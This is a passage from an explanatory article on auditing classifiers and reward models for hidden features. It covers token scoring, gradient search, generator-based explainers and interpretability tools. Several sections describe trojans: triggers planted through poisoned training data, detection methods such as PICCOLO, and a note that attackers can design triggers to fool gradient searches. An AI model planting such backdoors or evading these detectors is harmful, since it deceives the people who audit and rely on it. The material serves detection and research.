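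Testing every pair of words would find the feature, but 20,000 words form about 200 million pairs. At a thousandth of a second per query, that takes 55 hours, and testing every set of three words takes 42 years. A faster option is to repeat the single-word test with several sentences containing a common modifier. Trying each word after "The food was not" would reveal "bad" after 20,000 queries, but the analyst has to guess that "not" is worth including.

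In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested ten reward models, which give each chatbot reply a single score that developers use to train the chatbot. The researchers used the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as the reply, about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens. One model ranked "LOVE" and "felicity" near the top, while another from the same developer ranked "freedom" higher. Both gave very low scores to some terms for minority groups, which an analyst who explained only ordinary replies might never have noticed.

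The scores also depended on the question. Negative words scored higher when the researchers asked for the worst thing ever, but many tokens scored badly on both questions. A word's score in one neutral sentence is therefore not a fixed property of the word. Some tokens are fragments of words, so an analyst who wants to test "refund" should submit the whole word even if the model splits it.

### Searching for the strongest input

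Testing every sequence of several tokens is impossible, so Christian and colleagues used a search method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient. It starts from a string such as "x x x", uses the model's gradient to suggest replacements for individual tokens, and keeps those that improve the score. For one model, a short string of asterisks and "LIFE." scored 9.4, about twice as high as "LOVE" alone. Many of the highest-scoring strings were ungrammatical. They show what the model can respond to, but not whether it relies on the same features in normal text.

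The search can also miss the pair "not" and "bad". If the current text contains neither word, swapping in just one of them doesn't change the classifier's output, so the gradient doesn't favor either swap. Some methods avoid this by starting from a mixture of all words. Suppose the first of two places holds "not" with weight $a$, the second holds "bad" with weight $b$, and the classifier's output for the mixture is $2ab$. The gradient for $a$ is $2b$, which is positive whenever the mixture contains some "bad". In an even mixture of 20,000 words, however, $b$ is 1/20,000 and the gradient is only 0.0001, so the gradients for other words may easily be larger.

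*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on tampered models, describes how researchers use such mixtures to look for trojans. A trojan is a hidden rule that someone plants in a model, for example by adding altered texts to its training data, so that a secret trigger word changes the output. Finding a trojan is similar to the auditor's problem because ordinary tests do not contain the trigger. A method called PICCOLO inserts an unknown word into sample sentences, which do not need to contain the trigger, and adjusts the word's mixture until the classifier changes its decisions. PICCOLO then checks whether the classifier is unusually sensitive to any of the words with the largest weights in the mixture.

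PICCOLO reached an AUC of around 0.9 on 3,839 language models, about half of them with trojans. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen model with a trojan is rated more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. One team using this general approach scored 0.94 in both of two rounds of tests on sentiment classifiers, while another fell from 0.95 to 0.79.

These figures measure how well the methods detect tampered models, not how often they name the right words. PICCOLO does not try to recover exact triggers. Reese and colleagues also warn that the approach assumes a small, consistent trigger and struggles when several triggers lead to the same class or when a trigger resembles normal data. An attacker can design a trojan to mislead a gradient search, but nobody designs an accidental shortcut to do so, and the programme found that models often learn shortcuts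 that behave like trojans. However, a shortcut like "voucher" is an ordinary word in ordinary reviews, which makes it harder to tell apart from words such as "sturdy" that the classifier should use.

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to images without using any data. It adjusts the words of a prompt for an image generator until the resulting pictures strongly activate one class of an image classifier. A second model then describes what the pictures have in common. The generator and its vocabulary still limit the search. The prompt can use only words in the vocabularies of two language components, BERT and CLIP, so a concept without a suitable word is hard to reach.

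### Texts from a generator

A text generator can add words that an explainer could not produce by deleting words from the input. Whether those words receive scores depends on how the explainer fits its simple model.

*XPROAX* (Cai, Zimek and Ntoutsi, 2021) scores words that are missing from the input. It uses an autoencoder, a network that converts a text into a row of 128 numbers and converts such rows back into text. It starts with real texts that are close to the input but that the classifier puts in the other class. It then moves step by step between the rows for those texts, and from there towards the row for the input, converting the points along the way into new sentences. Finally, it fits a linear model to all the words in these sentences, so a word that appears in them but not in the input has its own coefficient.

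In one of their examples, a classifier of Yelp reviews rated "fries are n't worth coming back" as positive. LIME and XPROAX both attributed the rating to "worth", and that alone would suggest that the classifier could not handle negation. But XPROAX also gave a strong negative score to "not", which is not in the review. The classifier could apparently handle "not" and failed only on "n't".

XSPELLS, an older method, also generates sentences, but it fits its simple model to the numbers the autoencoder uses to represent each sentence rather than to its words. It can list the most common words in the new sentences, but it does not score them, and their frequencies do not show which ones changed the output.

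Cai and colleagues trained their generator on 200,000 texts from the same domain as the classifier's data. It replaces words outside its vocabulary with a marker for unknown words. If the shop's analyst trained it on film reviews, it would probably never produce "refund", and the method would still miss what the classifier had learned about that word. Even a generator with "refund" in its vocabulary may not use it, because the method looks for sentences close to the input.

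LIME-LLM, from Mihaila and colleagues, uses a large language model to replace words, which gives it a far wider vocabulary. For each text it creates 20 variants, each with a different set of words replaced. In half of them the replacements are meant to preserve the predicted class, and in the other half they are meant to change it. But like LIME, it then fits a linear model whose only inputs are which of the original words are still present. A new word is not an input, so it gets no score, and the linear model attributes its effect to the word it replaced.

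Suppose the language model turns "Great cast but boring plot" into "Great refund but boring plot". The shop classifier's log-odds fall by 3.0, from 1.1 to −1.9. The linear model can attribute the drop only to the absence of "cast", so this variant makes "cast" look strongly positive although the classifier ignores it. Other variants may reduce this error, but none can make the linear model attribute the drop to "refund".

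The researchers judged the explanations by how well they matched human rationales. The table shows the chance that a word people highlighted scores higher than one they did not, so random guessing would again score 0.5. In LLiMe, a rival method, a language model paraphrases the text freely.

| Method | Film-review sentences | Hateful and offensive posts | Ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
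| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM scores highest in every column. Its 135% improvement over LIME on ungrammatical sentences is less impressive than it sounds, because LIME did worse than guessing there and LIME-LLM was only moderately better. On a second measure, which penalises unhighlighted words more heavily when they are ranked near the top, integrated gradients did better on two of the three datasets. All these scores measure plausibility rather than faithfulness, because the standard is human highlights.

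The choice of language model also mattered. With GPT-4.1 instead of Claude Sonnet 4.5, LIME-LLM's score on film-review sentences fell from 0.681 to 0.578, below that of integrated gradients. LLiMe failed to produce a valid explanation for 86% of the hateful and offensive posts, probably because safety filters blocked the paraphrases. A generator asked to turn a complaint into praise is also much more likely to write "great" or "excellent" than "voucher". This approach therefore finds sensible features most easily, although an auditor is mostly looking for features that are not sensible.

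### Testing a proposed explanation

A generator can be more useful when someone has already proposed a feature. To test a hypothesis such as "mentions of a voucher make a review look positive", the analyst has a language model add the feature to some texts and remove it from others. If the classifier's output changes as predicted in both cases, the hypothesis gains support, even if none of the original texts contained the feature.

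*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates both steps for reward models. Its explainer, a language model, receives two replies to the same question and proposes behaviours that might explain why one scored higher. A second language model adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring reply, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scoring reply, which should lower its score. The researchers then trained the explainer to favour proposals that passed both tests. They evaluated it on 300 new pairs of replies, with three proposals for each pair.

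| Method, for the reward model FsfairX | Adding works | Removing works | Both work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of attributes | 27% | 28% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 44% | 36% |
| Explainer before training on test results | 45% | 42% | 32% |
| Explainer after training on test results | 65% | 59% | 48% |

Training on the test results helped with all three reward models and all three versions of the explainer. Even so, only 38% to 48% of proposals passed both tests. A proposal may also fail because of a poor rewrite, since it is difficult to add one behaviour to a reply without changing anything else.

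He and colleagues next used the explainer to look for biases. From 50 pairs of replies, they identified six suspicious preferences in one reward model, including preferences for padding, formal wording and precise statements of uncertainty. They added these features to the worse reply in many training pairs and trained the reward model to prefer the better reply anyway. Its score on a test of such weaknesses rose from 70.2 to 78.7. An equal amount of ordinary training data raised it to 76.2, so targeting the discovered biases accounts for only about 2.5 of the 8.5 points.

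The rewriting step can test a feature that no supplied text contains, but the explainer's proposals still come from differences between supplied replies. If no reply mentions a voucher, the explainer is unlikely to suggest one. A description method showed the same weakness when researchers gave it phrases from the wrong dataset. It therefore helps to get hypotheses from other sources too. For example, the shop's staff could have told the auditor about the voucher scheme, and two rewritten reviews would then have exposed the flaw.

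### Looking inside the model

You can read a linear classifier's weights without any texts, but a neural network has no separate weight for each word. The trojan programme's teams therefore looked for statistical patterns in the weights that distinguish tampered models from clean ones. This is fast and requires no inputs, but Reese and colleagues report that it works best on small models and with a set of reference models. It can show that a model is suspicious, but not which word is responsible.

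Other tools examine a network's internal activity as it processes a text. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) measured whether such tools reveal more than ordinary queries do. They trained 720 copies of a small language model, each to follow a different hidden rule. Every input listed ten fields, such as a car's colour and horsepower, and each rule used one to four of them to decide between yes and no. An AI agent saw the answers to 10 inputs and had to predict the answers to 90 others. Some agents also received a tool's output for the same 10 inputs.

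The researchers varied the explanations the models gave. A third of the models learned to give the true rule as their reason, a third learned to give a false rule, and the rest learned no explanation. The table shows how many answers the agents predicted correctly.

| Extra information | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
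| Gradient | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching, a refined gradient | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When a model's explanations of itself were accurate, prompting it for them was the best method. Otherwise, only the gradient methods helped reliably, by about 3 to 5 points. The last three tools in the table, which look for meaningful features, intermediate predictions or paths of influence inside the network, did not. Zhong and colleagues traced this to what the tools' outputs reflected, since relevance patching mostly tracked whether a field mattered to the rule, while the logit lens mostly tracked which field it was, regardless of the rule.

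A simple program without access to the models' internals scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three settings. It listed decision trees that fitted the 10 known answers and combined their votes. Knowing the form of the rule therefore helped almost as much as using the best tool. An AI research agent ran 78 experiments over about 25 hours to try to improve on relevance patching, and gained only one or two points.

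These results come from one small model and artificial rules. Every input contained all ten fields, so the agents never had to find a feature that was missing from every input. An auditor whose texts lack "voucher" has a harder task, and tools that run on those texts would have even less information to work with.

### Building models that are easier to read

Some researchers conclude that explaining a finished network is the wrong approach. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary training does nothing to ensure that explanations of a model are valid. For example, a tool may show that the network contains some information without showing that the network uses it. They propose building the explanation into the model instead.

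The language model Steerling-8B passes its internal state through a layer of named concepts just before the output. The score of each possible next word is exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions and a remainder. An analyst can therefore see how strongly a concept supports an output without first finding a text that involves the concept. For the shop, the simplest version of this idea is a linear classifier, which gives each word one weight. But these weights cannot represent how "not bad" differs in effect from its separate words, so the shop might lose accuracy.

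Madsen and colleagues report a moderate drop in performance. The concept layer adds 4% to the model's size, and Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In their experiments, the drop stayed roughly constant as models grew. Preparing the data took more work, since it required defining more than 33,000 concepts and labelling over a trillion tokens with them. The approach also requires training a new model, so it does not help an auditor who has to judge an existing one.

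No list of concepts covers everything, so the model also has a separate channel for information that fits none of the named concepts. If "mentions a voucher" is not on the list, it may influence the output through that channel without being identified. The step from concepts to output is transparent, but an ordinary neural network still determines which words activate a concept. Someone would still have to give the model a text containing "voucher" to learn that the word activates the concept of a satisfied customer.
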